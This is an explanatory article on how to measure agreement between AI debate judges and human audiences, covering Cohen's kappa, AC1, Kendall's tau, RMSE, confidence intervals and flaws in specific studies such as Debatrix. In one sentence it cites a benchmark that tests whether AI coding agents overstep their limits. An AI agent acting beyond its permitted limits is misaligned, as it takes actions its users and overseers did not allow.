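De Wynter and Yuan also played audio versions of the debates to 15 other people in three groups of five. One group didn't know that AI was involved, one knew that at least one player was an AI but not which, and one knew exactly which players were AIs. Agreement between the groups about the winner was 0.31, somewhat lower than among the professionals. The difference may not be due to expertise, since the groups knew different things about the speakers. Some listeners in the group that didn't know about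 the AI chose a winner based on whether they agreed with a player's position, which the "ordinary intelligent voter" is not supposed to do.

### How the language models compared

De Wynter and Yuan gave the same scoring instructions to four language models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a smaller version of DeepSeek R1. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

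The human verdicts were fairly even: 39% for the first player, 37% for the second and 24% draws. GPT-4o chose the second player in 55% of debates, and the models' average was 62%. The second player was usually a language model, so this could be a preference for the second position or for machine-written arguments, which the study can't separate.

GPT-4o called a draw in one of the 51 debates (2%), and the other models did so rarely or never. This limits how well they could score, because a model that never calls a draw must disagree with the human verdict in at least 24% of these debates.

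The models were also less consistent than the humans, whose choice of winner matched their own argument scores 73% of the time. The models averaged 55%, with Phi-3.5 at 71%, o3-mini at 37% and DeepSeek R1 at 35%. De Wynter and Yuan conclude from results like these that the models did not understand the debates or the task. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since the humans had them too, and a debater can win with one decisive argument against several decent ones. But DeepSeek R1's argument scores had so little to do with its verdicts that it would be unwise to treat the scores as its reasons.

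GPT-4o did better at choosing winners than that conclusion suggests. Its kappa with the combined human verdict was 0.49, higher than the 0.41 among the annotators themselves. This doesn't make it a better judge than the annotators, because a majority verdict from five people is steadier than one person's opinion and so easier to match. But the humans' 0.86 is the wrong standard for judging GPT-4o's choice of winners, because the annotators reached that level only when they scored arguments and agreed far less about who had won.

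### What adjudicators can explain

Adjudicators disagree, but unlike most audience members they are trained and must give reasons. At the world championships, inexperienced judges may start as trainees, who join the discussion but cannot vote. Judges also rate one another, and the organisers use the ratings to choose panel chairs. When a panel announces its ranking, it has to compare the teams, say which arguments mattered and explain how the other side answered them. It must keep this separate from advice about what a team could have said, because an argument that nobody made cannot affect the result.

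Judges at the National Debate Tournament have explained their decisions in writing, and an online index called *Judges Ballots* lists ballots for fifteen finals between 2000 and 2015. Where a panel was split, ballots from both sides would let a researcher check whether an AI judge's reasoning addressed the question that divided the humans, even if it voted for the losing side. In the 2013 final, for example, Foley thought the decisive question was whether the two approaches could be combined. An AI judge could have considered that question and still voted for Northwestern, the losing team. It could also have matched the result by voting for Emporia State because its speakers sounded confident, without considering the question.

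A judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones. The world championships manual warns panels against deciding quickly and then constructing a justification to fit the decision. It says this is especially likely when all the judges begin with the same ranking, so even the reasons given for a unanimous verdict may need checking against the debate.

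## Which number should report the agreement?

An AI judge can match the human verdict in 74% of debates even though its answers contain no information about who won. Suppose a judge and an audience decide the same 100 debates:

| | Audience: Con | Audience: Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Con | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Judge: Pro | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the audience agreed on 74 of the 100 debates: 72 where both chose Con and 2 where both chose Pro. When the judge answered "Con", the audience chose Con in 72 of 90 debates, or 80%. When it answered "Pro", the audience chose Con in 8 of 10, which is also 80%. Knowing the judge's answer therefore doesn't help predict the audience's. A program that always answered "Con" would have agreed with the audience in 80% of the debates.

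### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate shows how often the judge and the audience will disagree, which may be all an organiser wants to know. It doesn't show how often a judge with no insight would have agreed with the audience.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept its own habits:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the judge's verdict is "Con" in 90% of debates and the audience's is "Con" in 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would be "Con" in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of debates and both would be "Pro" in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Chance agreement is 74%, the same as the observed agreement, so κ = 0.

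Another judge could also agree with this audience 74% of the time and get a much higher kappa. Suppose it answers "Con" in 60 debates and "Pro" in 40, and correctly answers "Pro" in 17 of the 20 debates that Pro won. Chance agreement falls to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, and κ = 0.18 / 0.44 = 0.41.

Kappa doesn't show what kind of mistake a judge makes. In the first example, the judge said "Con" in 90 debates and the audience in 80, so they could have agreed on at most 90 of the 100 debates, which would have given κ = 0.62. A low kappa can mean that the judge chooses one side too often, chooses each side in the wrong debates, or both.

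Researchers often describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". Landis and Koch, who proposed these labels in 1977, gave no evidence for the boundaries. In de Wynter and Yuan's study, the annotators' 0.41 and GPT-4o's 0.49 would both be "moderate", but that label is little help in deciding whether either is good enough for a tournament.

### When one side nearly always wins

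Critics of kappa object that it can give a good judge a poor score when one side wins most of the debates. Suppose a judge names the right winner 90% of the time, whichever side won. If each side wins 500 of 1,000 debates, kappa is 0.80. If Con wins 950 of them, the judge gets 855 of the 950 Con wins and 45 of the 50 Pro wins right. The agreement rate is still 90%, but chance agreement rises from 50% to 82.4%, so kappa drops to 0.43.

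Kappa cannot measure agreement when the same side wins every debate. The negative side won all ten National Debate Tournament finals from 1947 to 1956. A judge that got nine of them right would have κ = 0, as would one that got none right. For a judge that got all ten right, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

Similar results occur in real data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media posts to track harms from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 on some sets where one of two annotators always gave the most common answer. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether AI coding agents overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation. On two rare types, its kappas were −0.01 and −0.02 despite high raw agreement.

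Some researchers therefore leave kappa out. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), whose validation sets were lopsided by design, reports the agreement rate and two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two possible answers, which gives 2pₒ − 1, or 0.48 for the opening example. Since PABAK depends only on the agreement rate, it has the same limitation.

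The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to be less sensitive to lopsided outcomes. It has the same form as kappa but subtracts a different quantity:

AC1 = (pₒ − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average of the two judges' shares of "Con" answers. Gwet assumes that judges are certain about some cases and flip a coin on the rest. Coin flips would push the totals towards an even split, so very lopsided totals suggest that the judges guessed little. AC1 then subtracts little for chance. In the opening example, π = 0.85 and γ = 0.255, so AC1 is a respectable 0.65 even though the judge's answers carried no information.

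In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend using AC1 in all cases. They asked three evaluators to classify 57 medical trials. One question was whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. On that question, observed agreement was 0.84, kappa 0.04 and AC1 0.88. Zec and colleagues consider the kappa misleading because the evaluators obviously agreed most of the time.

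One evaluator put all 57 trials under "individual", and so disagreed whenever either of the others chose "community", which they did four and six times. The high agreement mostly reflects how rare "community" trials were, and a kappa near zero seems a fair summary of how well the three could identify them together.

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) makes a more basic objection. If two independent judges each say "Con" with probability π, they disagree with probability 2π(1 − π). This is γ, so AC1 uses the expected rate of disagreement where it should use the expected rate of agreement. For a fixed agreement rate, AC1 rises as outcomes become more lopsided, even though lopsided outcomes make chance agreement more likely. In the paper's example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases but never say "no" to the same one. They agree on 80% of cases,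 the lowest rate possible when each says "yes" that often, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

The complaint against kappa is also weaker for debate judges than it first appears. In the example where Con won 950 of 1,000 debates, the judge answered "Pro" 140 times and was wrong 95 of those times, so anyone who relied on a "Pro" verdict would be misled about two-thirds of the time. The drop in kappa reflects this real problem for the user, even though the judge's skill hasn't changed.

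Researchers can show the skill separately by giving the judge's accuracy for each side. This judge found 90% of both the Con wins and the Pro wins, while the judge in the opening example found 90% of the Con wins but only 10% of the Pro wins. These figures distinguish the judges more clearly than any of the coefficients, and they don't depend on how often each side wins.

### Scores and near misses

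Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. That suits a verdict with two possible winners, but a judge who gives a speech 4 out of 5 is closer to a person who gave it 5 than to one who gave it 1. Weighted kappa attaches a penalty to each kind of disagreement:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the share of speeches that one judge scores *i* and the other scores *j*, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that pair of scores. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the scores, so the penalty for 5 against 1 is four times the penalty for 5 against 4. Quadratic weights square the distance, so it is 16 times as large. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratic weights for one of its ordered scores because exact matching treats a small disagreement the same as a large one.

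Weighted kappa depends on the choice of weights. If a draw lies halfway between the two possible winners, confusing a draw with a win counts half as much as naming the wrong winner under linear weights, and a quarter as much under quadratic weights. A judge that often mistakes draws for wins would therefore look better under quadratic weights. A weighted kappa means little unless the researchers say which weights they used.

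### Kendall's tau and the order of a ranking

Kendall's tau measures whether two judges put things in the same order. It takes every possible pair of items and counts the pairs that both judges order the same way (C) and the pairs that they order in opposite ways (D). For *n* items without ties,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.5 means that the judges order 75% of the pairs of speeches the same way. Each reversed pair lowers tau by the same amount, whether the two speeches are almost equal in quality or are the best and the worst. Tau also ignores the level of the scores, so an AI judge that gave every speaker ten points less than the human judges did would still have a tau of 1.

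A judge can be unreliable on single verdicts and still produce a good ranking. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. They compared each verdict with the human vote, then used all the verdicts to rank the nine chatbots.

The median kappa was only 0.22, and the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached 0.30. But the rankings from Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, so each put 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the same order as the human ranking did. Each judge saw most pairs of chatbots more than 100 times, so many errors on single comparisons cancelled out. Some apparent errors may also have come from the voters, since each comparison had only one vote.

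Errors that consistently favour the same chatbots don't cancel. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each had a tau of 0.67 (30 of 36 pairs in agreement), and GPT-6 Luna had 0.17 (21 of 36). Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. A researcher ranking thirty debating systems could therefore use a judge with a low kappa, but only after checking its ranking against a human one. Wrong verdicts matter more in a tournament, because each team debates only a few times and a single one can knock it out.

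### Why models can rank speeches well but score them low

Kappa and tau can lead to different conclusions about the same judge. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 people.

The kappa calculation starts with pairs of people who rated the same speeches and measures how well the two agree. It then replaces one person with a model and measures how well the model agrees with the other person. Averaging over many pairs gives one figure for agreement between two people and another for agreement between a person and a model. By this measure, some models, such as Qwen-72B, agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

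For tau, Sternlicht and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the ranking by average human score. Kappa compares the model with individual raters, so the two measures use different human scores as well as different formulas. A single rater may be harsh or may dislike a speech that most people enjoy, but averaging 15 ratings removes much of this variation. A model that reproduced the average perfectly would have a tau of 1, but its kappa with individual raters would be lower because they disagree with one another.

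Larger models generally did better on both measures, and scores rose markedly at about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Llama-3.1-8B did well on kappa but did worse on tau than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

A difference in scoring levels could produce this pattern. The effect is easiest to see with quadratic weights. If a model and a rater spread their scores equally widely, with standard deviation *s*, and their average scores differ by *d*, then

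κ_w = r / (1 + d²/2s²)

where *r* is the correlation between their scores. Suppose one model has a correlation of 0.5 with the rater and the same average score. Its kappa is 0.50. Another model has a correlation of 0.7 but scores speeches one standard deviation lower on average, so its kappa is 0.7 / 1.5 = 0.47. The second model is better at telling good speeches from bad ones, but its kappa is slightly lower because it is stricter. Unweighted kappa can be harsher still, since a score that is one point too low earns no credit at all.

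In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht and colleagues found that models with more than 7 billion parameters tended to score speeches lower than people did, even though the models' rankings closely matched the human ones. Both can be true because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order unchanged.

The gap may vary from speech to speech. The stronger models tended to give low scores especially to machine-generated speeches. If people already ranked most of those speeches near the bottom, marking them down further would widen the gap without changing the order much. Strong models rated GPT-4.1's speeches above those of human experts, so a general dislike of machine-written text doesn't explain the low scores.

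Whether a difference in level matters depends on how people use the scores. A debater choosing between two drafts only needs the judge to prefer the better one. But a school that passes every speech scoring at least 3 out of 5 would fail too many pupils if it used a strict model. *BenGER* (2026), which tests AI systems on German legal problems with a pass mark of 50 out of 100, found that changing the AI grader moved the scores up or down but kept the systems in the same order.

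Researchers can check both correlation and agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first required AI judges to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and 36 of 54 judges passed. It then compared the kappa between each of those judges and people with the kappa between people, and only 27 judges reached the top tier. The other nine tracked the human scores closely but did not agree with them well enough to reach that tier.

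### Root mean square error when debates can tie

The agreement rate treats a missed tie as just as bad as naming the wrong winner. To give partial credit, Liang and colleagues assigned 0 to a win for Pro, 0.5 to a tie and 1 to a win for Con in the 100 DebateArt debates of their test set. They then calculated the root mean square error:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ(aᵢ − hᵢ)²]

Here aᵢ is the AI judge's verdict on debate *i*, hᵢ is the human verdict, and N is the number of debates. Naming the wrong winner adds 1 to the sum, and confusing a tie with a win adds 0.25. Lower scores are better. Liang and colleagues multiply the scores by 100.

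Debatrix had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 42.2, or 0.422 on a scale from 0 to 1, when its verdicts came from the points it gave each debater. Its mean squared error was therefore 0.178. A judge could get that result by naming the wrong winner in about 18 of 100 debates, or by calling a tie in about 71 that had a winner, and getting the rest right. The first judge would agree with people 82% of the time and the second 29%, so the RMSE isn't the share of debates Debatrix got wrong.

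The measure also favours cautious answers. When a debate has a winner, a judge that is unsure who won gets a penalty of 0.25 for answering "tie", but an average of 0.5 for picking a side at random. Answering "tie" every time would have scored about 48 on these debates, slightly better than ChatGPT's 50 to 51.

### Rank distance for four-team debates

The distance that Tiwari and colleagues use to score a ranking of four teams is

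Δ = Σ|rᵢ − gᵢ|

Here rᵢ is the place the model gives team *i*, and gᵢ is the place the panel gives it. Statisticians call this sum Spearman's footrule. When neither ranking has ties, the sum is always even, because the places some teams gain must equal the places others lose.

A random ranking is equally likely to put the team that came first in any of the four places, so the average error for that team is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.5. The average error is also 1.5 for the last team, and it is (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1 for each middle team. The average total is therefore 1.5 + 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 5, or 1.25 per team.

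The same method works for any number of competitors, *n*. Across all combinations of true place and guessed place, a distance of *d* occurs 2(n − d) times. Adding up all the distances gives n(n² − 1)/3. Each true place is paired with *n* equally likely guesses, so dividing by *n* gives the average total error of a random ranking:

(n² − 1) / 3

This is 5 for four teams and 21 for the eight speakers in a debate, or about 2.6 places per speaker.

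Tiwari and colleagues report an average verdict error of about 1 for all three models they tested, but they don't say whether this is per team. Their formula gives a total for the whole debate, and a total of 1 would be far better than the 5 expected by chance. The total for one debate can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so a model averaging 1 would have to rank all four teams perfectly in at least half of the debates. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of even the best model as "considerably unreliable".

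The results chart suggests that the reported error is an average per team. Tiwari and colleagues label its vertical axis "mean absolute error", and the axis runs from 0 to 5 for all three tasks. For one task, ranking the eight speakers, random guessing would give a total error of 21. If the chart showed totals, every model would have done far better than random guessing on this task, but they describe the models' errors as high.

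So the right comparison is between the models' error of 1 place per team and the 1.25 expected from random guessing, or a total of about 4 against 5. The models removed about a fifth of the error from guessing. But they did only about as well as a judge that called the debate a four-way tie. That judge would give every team the average place of 2.5, so its errors would be 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which also average 1 per team. The models couldn't declare a tie because the instructions required a complete ranking.

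Rank distance also weights every place equally. Swapping first and second adds 2 to the distance, and so does swapping third and fourth, although only the swap of first and second changes the winner. A reader who cares about winners also needs to know how often the model put the right team first, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

Tiwari and colleagues' test of speaker scores needs a baseline too. The models' scores were within 5 points of the panel's about 70% of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that 5 points is a generous margin. The panels' scores averaged 80.25 with a standard deviation of only 2.69. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, implies that at least 71% of them were within 5 points of that average. If the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be about 94%. A program that gave every speaker 80.25 would therefore have done at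 least as well as the models.

### What readers need beside the figure

The most useful addition is the full table of verdicts, like the one for the opening example. A reader can use its four numbers to calculate the agreement rate, kappa, AC1 and the accuracy for each side. If the judge or the people can declare a tie, the table needs a third row or column. Four-team rankings don't fit in a small table, so researchers would need to publish the predicted and actual rankings for each debate.

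The chance level matters because it may not be what readers assume. Liang and colleagues also tested models on 22 British Parliamentary debates, asking them to name the best of the four teams. Two teams advanced in 16 of these debates, and either counted as a correct answer. A random guess would therefore be right 43% of the time, not 25%, so GPT-4's score of 35% was below chance.

Researchers also need to say how they handled ties. Han and Kim excluded tied human votes but let the AI judges declare ties. They also recorded a tie when swapping the order of the two answers changed a judge's verdict. GPT-6 Luna tied in 22% of comparisons, so it could agree with people at most 78% of the time. If the remaining verdicts split evenly between the two positions, a judge with tie rate *t* can reach a kappa of at most (1 − t)/(1 + t), which is 0.64 for Luna. Its actual kappa was 0.05, so ties explain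 only part of the shortfall.

Differences in how often models declare ties can also distort comparisons between them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which had eight models compare chatbot answers containing advertisements, warns that these differences affect both raw and chance-corrected agreement. Sometimes researchers decide what counts as a tie. When Liang and colleagues judged debaters' sources and language, they counted scores up to three points apart on a ten-point scale as ties, because human voters tied on these qualities in about two-thirds of debates. With a narrower margin, the same scores would have produced fewer ties and a different error.

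Suppose an audience picks a winner in each of 100 debates. A judge declares a tie in 30 of them and picks the same winner as the audience in 63 of the other 70. The judge's agreement rate is 90% if the researchers drop the ties, 78% if they count each tie as half an agreement, and 63% if they count ties as errors.

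## How much can a handful of debates show?

An AI judge that picks the same winner as the audience in all five debates may still be no better than chance at judging debates. Someone flipping a coin would match all five once in 32 attempts, on average. Researchers usually also count the opposite extreme, no matches, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06. Even a perfect score on five debates is therefore not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

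With ten debates, the AI judge must match the human vote in nine to beat chance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.02), because eight matches give p = 0.11. With 22 debates it needs 17 matches, since 16 give p = 0.052, and with 100 it needs 61. These thresholds assume that each side wins about half the time. If one side usually wins, the judge has to beat a baseline that always picks that side, which is harder than beating a coin flip.

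Small tests also miss good judges, so a judge that fails on ten debates could easily be a decent one. Suppose a judge would agree with audiences 70% of the time in the long run on similar debates. With ten debates and a pass mark of nine matches, it would pass only 15% of the time. With 22 debates and a pass mark of 17, it would pass 31% of the time, and with 50 debates and a pass mark of 33, it would pass 78% of the time.

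*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes an even smaller test, in which the team chose an AI jury by trying candidate models on six sample debates. The team reports that some candidates agreed with human experts more than others did, and that some consistently favoured one side. With six debates, a candidate has to match the experts on every one to do significantly better than chance (p = 0.03), and a single miss raises p to 0.22. Candidates whose scores differed by one or two debates could easily have been equally good.

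### The range around an agreement rate

A p-value only compares the judge with a coin. A confidence interval shows which agreement rates are compatible with the result. The textbook version takes the observed rate p̂ from *n* debates and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

p̂ ± 1.96 √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

After five matches out of five, p̂ is 1 and the square root is zero, so this interval runs from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that no uncertainty remains after five debates. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the formula on small test sets. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the formula for large sets. They simulated 80,000 sets of 3 to 100 items for which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

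They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate θ for which the observed p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of p̂. With z = 1.96, solving for θ gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a judge that matches 70% of verdicts, the interval narrows slowly:

| Debates | Matches | 95% Wilson interval |
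|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 30 | 21 | 52% to 83% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 320 | 224 | 65% to 75% |

Estimating the rate to within 5 points therefore takes about 320 debates, and estimating it to within 2.5 points takes nearly 1,300. The formula is approximate, so it can disagree with an exact calculation in borderline cases. For five matches out of five, it gives a range of 57% to 100%, which excludes 50% even though the exact p-value is 0.06.

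Roush and colleagues report that DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated rounds, and the same formula gives an interval of 64% to 95% for that win rate. They also report that the system won 90% of its ten rounds on the negative side and 80% of its ten on the affirmative, a difference of one round.

An interval accounts only for luck in which debates were sampled. Zhang and Gonzalez (2025), in *An AI-Driven Debate Judging System Using Emotional and Content Analysis*, tested a program called Blitz Debate on 42 Lincoln-Douglas debates, a one-against-one format popular in American schools. It picked the correct winner in 38 of them (90.5%), which gives an interval of 78% to 96%. But in the printed list of correct answers, the last 30 debates alternate perfectly between affirmative and negative wins, a pattern that would occur by chance about once in 500 million times. Somebody may have sorted the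 debates into that order, which could be harmless, but readers would need to know how the list was made before trusting the 90.5%.

### How Debatrix judges a debate

Liang and colleagues published the best-documented test on whole tournament debates in 2024, along with Debatrix. Their test set, PanelBench, consists of the 100 written debates from DebateArt and the 22 British Parliamentary debates mentioned earlier. They used January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 (which they call ChatGPT) and GPT-4, both long out of date.

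Debatrix analyzes debates one speech at a time because the average tournament debate, at about 15,100 tokens, left little room within ChatGPT's 16,385-token limit. The model writes an analysis of the first speech and stores it. For each later speech, it receives the full text of that speech but only its own analyses of the earlier ones. In tournament debates, these analyses were about a sixth as long as the speeches. After the last speech, the model uses all the analyses to assess the debate.

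Debatrix does this separately for each quality it judges: argument, sources and language, plus "clash" (how well the teams answer one another) in tournament debates. A final step combines the assessments into a verdict. The qualities count equally in tournament debates, while in online debates argument has a weight of 3 and the others 2 each, roughly as on DebateArt's score sheet. Liang and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed, including one called Chronological, which goes speech by speech but considers all the qualities at once.

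### The 22 tournament debates

Liang and colleagues ran each system three times on each debate, for 66 runs per system. ChatGPT on its own finished nine and got none right. Debatrix, using the same model, finished all 66 and named a winning team in 34. GPT-4, which could read a whole debate at once, was right in 23.

A random choice would be right 43.2% of the time, since most of these debates had two winners. Some constant answers do much better or worse than that:

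| Judge or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always Opening Opposition | 72.7% |
| Debatrix | 51.5% |
| Random choice | 43.2% |
| Always Opening Government | 36.4% |
| Always Closing Government | 36.4% |
| GPT-4 | 34.8% |
| Chronological | 30.3% |
| Always Closing Opposition | 27.3% |

If we treat the set as 22 debates, the Wilson interval around Debatrix's 51.5% runs from about 32% to 71%. That range includes 43.2%, the score for choosing at random, so the test doesn't show that Debatrix did better than random. The interval around GPT-4's score, 19% to 56%, also includes 43.2%, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4 did worse than random either.

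The "Always Opening Opposition" rule benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand that this team would advance in 16 of the 22 debates. If all four teams had equal chances, one of them would do that well less than 2% of the time, so Opening Opposition may have had a real advantage in these rounds, though not necessarily at other tournaments. Anyone who reports 51.5% on this set should still mention that this rule, which ignores the speeches, gets 72.7%.

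GPT-4 chose Closing Opposition, the team that speaks last, in 56 of its 66 runs and Closing Government in the other ten. Debatrix spread its choices much more evenly, with 13 for Opening Government, 21 for Opening Opposition, 15 for Closing Government and 17 for Closing Opposition.

These counts explain nearly all of the gap between the two systems. If each had named each team as often as it did, but in debates picked at random, GPT-4 would have averaged about 18.9 correct answers and Debatrix about 30.1. GPT-4's average is lower because it nearly always chose the team with the fewest wins. The actual scores were 23 and 34, each about four higher than these averages. Debatrix improved on GPT-4 by avoiding its habit of choosing the last team, but there is no sign that it was better at telling which debates a given team had won.

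### The 100 online debates

Of the 100 DebateArt debates, Con won 56, Pro won 37 and seven were ties. Liang and colleagues scored the systems by root mean square error. A program that always answered "tie" would have an error of 48.2 but agree with the voters in only seven debates. One that always answered "Con" would agree with them in 56, but its error would be higher, at 62.2.

The measure rewards hedging because answering "tie" when a debate has a winner adds only a quarter as much error as naming the wrong side. If a debate has a winner and there is a 70% chance that it's Con, answering "Con" gives an average error of 0.30, while "tie" gives 0.25. Naming a winner lowers the expected error only when that answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Many judges that would be useful in practice are less reliable than that, and they could reduce their error by answering "tie" instead.

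Debatrix had an error of about 42, clearly below 48.2. GPT-4's error was 44.8 when Liang and colleagues compared the points it gave each debater and 46.6 when it named a winner directly. Debatrix's advantage over GPT-4 was statistically significant when the systems named the winner directly (p = 0.03) but not when their points determined the winner (p = 0.26).

DebateArt's voters also decide who did better on each quality, and no version of the program matched those votes better than always answering "tie" would. On argument, always answering "tie" gives an error of 47.2, while Debatrix had an error of 47.5 and the other versions did worse. On sources, where voters tied in 67 debates, always answering "tie" gives 28.7 and the best system got 32.5. On language, the figures are 29.2 and 32.6. These results are hard to reconcile with Debatrix's better overall result, because the vote on argument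 largely determined who won overall. With 100 debates, luck could account for part of the discrepancy.

### Three runs are not three debates

The 66 tournament runs cover only 22 debates, each judged three times, and the three runs on each debate were probably much alike. If Debatrix misunderstood an argument that decided a debate, it would probably misunderstand it again on the second and third runs. Liang and colleagues also set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The runs weren't all identical, because the number of correct answers would then be a multiple of three, and it was 34. Treating the runs as 66 separate debates would shrink the interval around 51.5% to between 40% and 63%, which is probably too narrow.

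How much the extra runs are worth depends on how similar they are. Suppose researchers collect *m* verdicts on each of *n* debates, and ρ is the correlation between getting one verdict right and getting another right on the same debate. The set is then worth about

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

debates with one verdict each. If the runs always agree, ρ = 1 and the 22 debates are still worth 22. If ρ = 0.5, they are worth 33. They would be worth 66 only if success on one run revealed nothing about success on the next.

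*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains this by splitting the uncertainty in a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the model's inconsistency. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. In the paper's worked example, questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3. At that value, 22 debates run three times each would give about as much precision as 40 debates run once, and no number of repeats would give more precision than 66 debates run once.

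Repeats are more useful for comparing models than for estimating a single score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget to estimate scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that put new questions first. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that averaging repeated answers often makes a test much more sensitive. In such a comparison, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, so the models' own inconsistency makes up more of the remaining variation. For estimating an agreement rate, a new debate is nearly always more useful than a repeat, though repeats still help if no more debates are available.

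The same problem arises when several people read the same debates. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, asked three student volunteers to judge 50 debates between the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The students agreed with GPT-4 on the result of 43, 41 and 38 debates, an average of 81.3%. Treating their judgments as 150 separate comparisons would give an interval of 74% to 87%, but they cover only 50 debates, which widens the interval to 68% to 90%.

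Even 50 may overstate the number of independent results, because the debates covered only 25 topics. The two models debated each topic twice, swapping sides in between. Counting topics instead of debates widens the interval to 62–92%. GPT-4 gave both debates to the larger model on seven topics and never gave both to the smaller one. On the other 18 topics, unless GPT-4 called a draw, the same side won both times, regardless of which model defended it. A student who disagreed with GPT-4 about which side had the better case could therefore easily have disagreed in both debates.

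The extra readers do help show how much the result depends on who reads the debates. The three student volunteers' individual rates ranged from 76% to 86%. But three people are a very small sample, and more debates wouldn't change that.

Researchers also collect repeated verdicts when they put an AI judge to use. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) used Debatrix, now running on GPT-4o-mini, and three experienced human judges to score AI debaters. The team ran Debatrix three times on each debate to make the assessment more reliable. Repetition reduces the effect of chance on the verdict, but a bias in Debatrix would affect all three runs.

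### Is one judge better than another?

When two AI judges read the same debates, a researcher can compare them one debate at a time. McNemar's test uses only the debates in which exactly one judge was right, since the others don't help to separate the judges. It calculates how often fair coin flips would split those debates at least this unevenly. If judge A alone was right in nine debates and judge B alone in one, p = 0.02, however many debates they agreed on.

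A paired comparison, which compares results item by item, usually detects smaller differences than comparing two overall rates. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of them need a gap of around 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 if only their totals are compared. A paired comparison reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem can reduce it to between 2 and 4.

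Even with 22 debates, one judge has to lead another by at least six debates for the difference to be statistically significant. With one verdict per debate, six wins to none gives p = 0.03, while five to none gives p = 0.06. Six debates out of 22 is 27 percentage points. Debatrix's lead over GPT-4 was about 17 points, or fewer than four debates.

Liang and colleagues nevertheless report p = 0.0522 for this comparison and p = 0.0094 for Debatrix against Chronological. The test must have treated the 66 runs as separate debates. Debatrix was right in 11 more runs than GPT-4, and with that lead, an exact McNemar test gives 0.0522 only if Debatrix alone was right 19 times and GPT-4 alone eight times. Those 27 disagreements are more than 22 debates could produce. Debatrix's lead of 14 runs over Chronological similarly gives 0.0094 only with a split of 20 to 6, or 26 disagreements.

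If the three runs on each debate had always agreed, 19 to 8 would correspond to roughly six debates to three (p = 0.51), and 20 to 6 to about seven to two (p = 0.18). Since the runs didn't always agree, the right values probably lie between these and the published ones. A sounder analysis would average the three runs on each debate, then compare the 22 pairs of averages. That would use the extra runs without counting them as new debates.

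### Debates with the same speakers or motion

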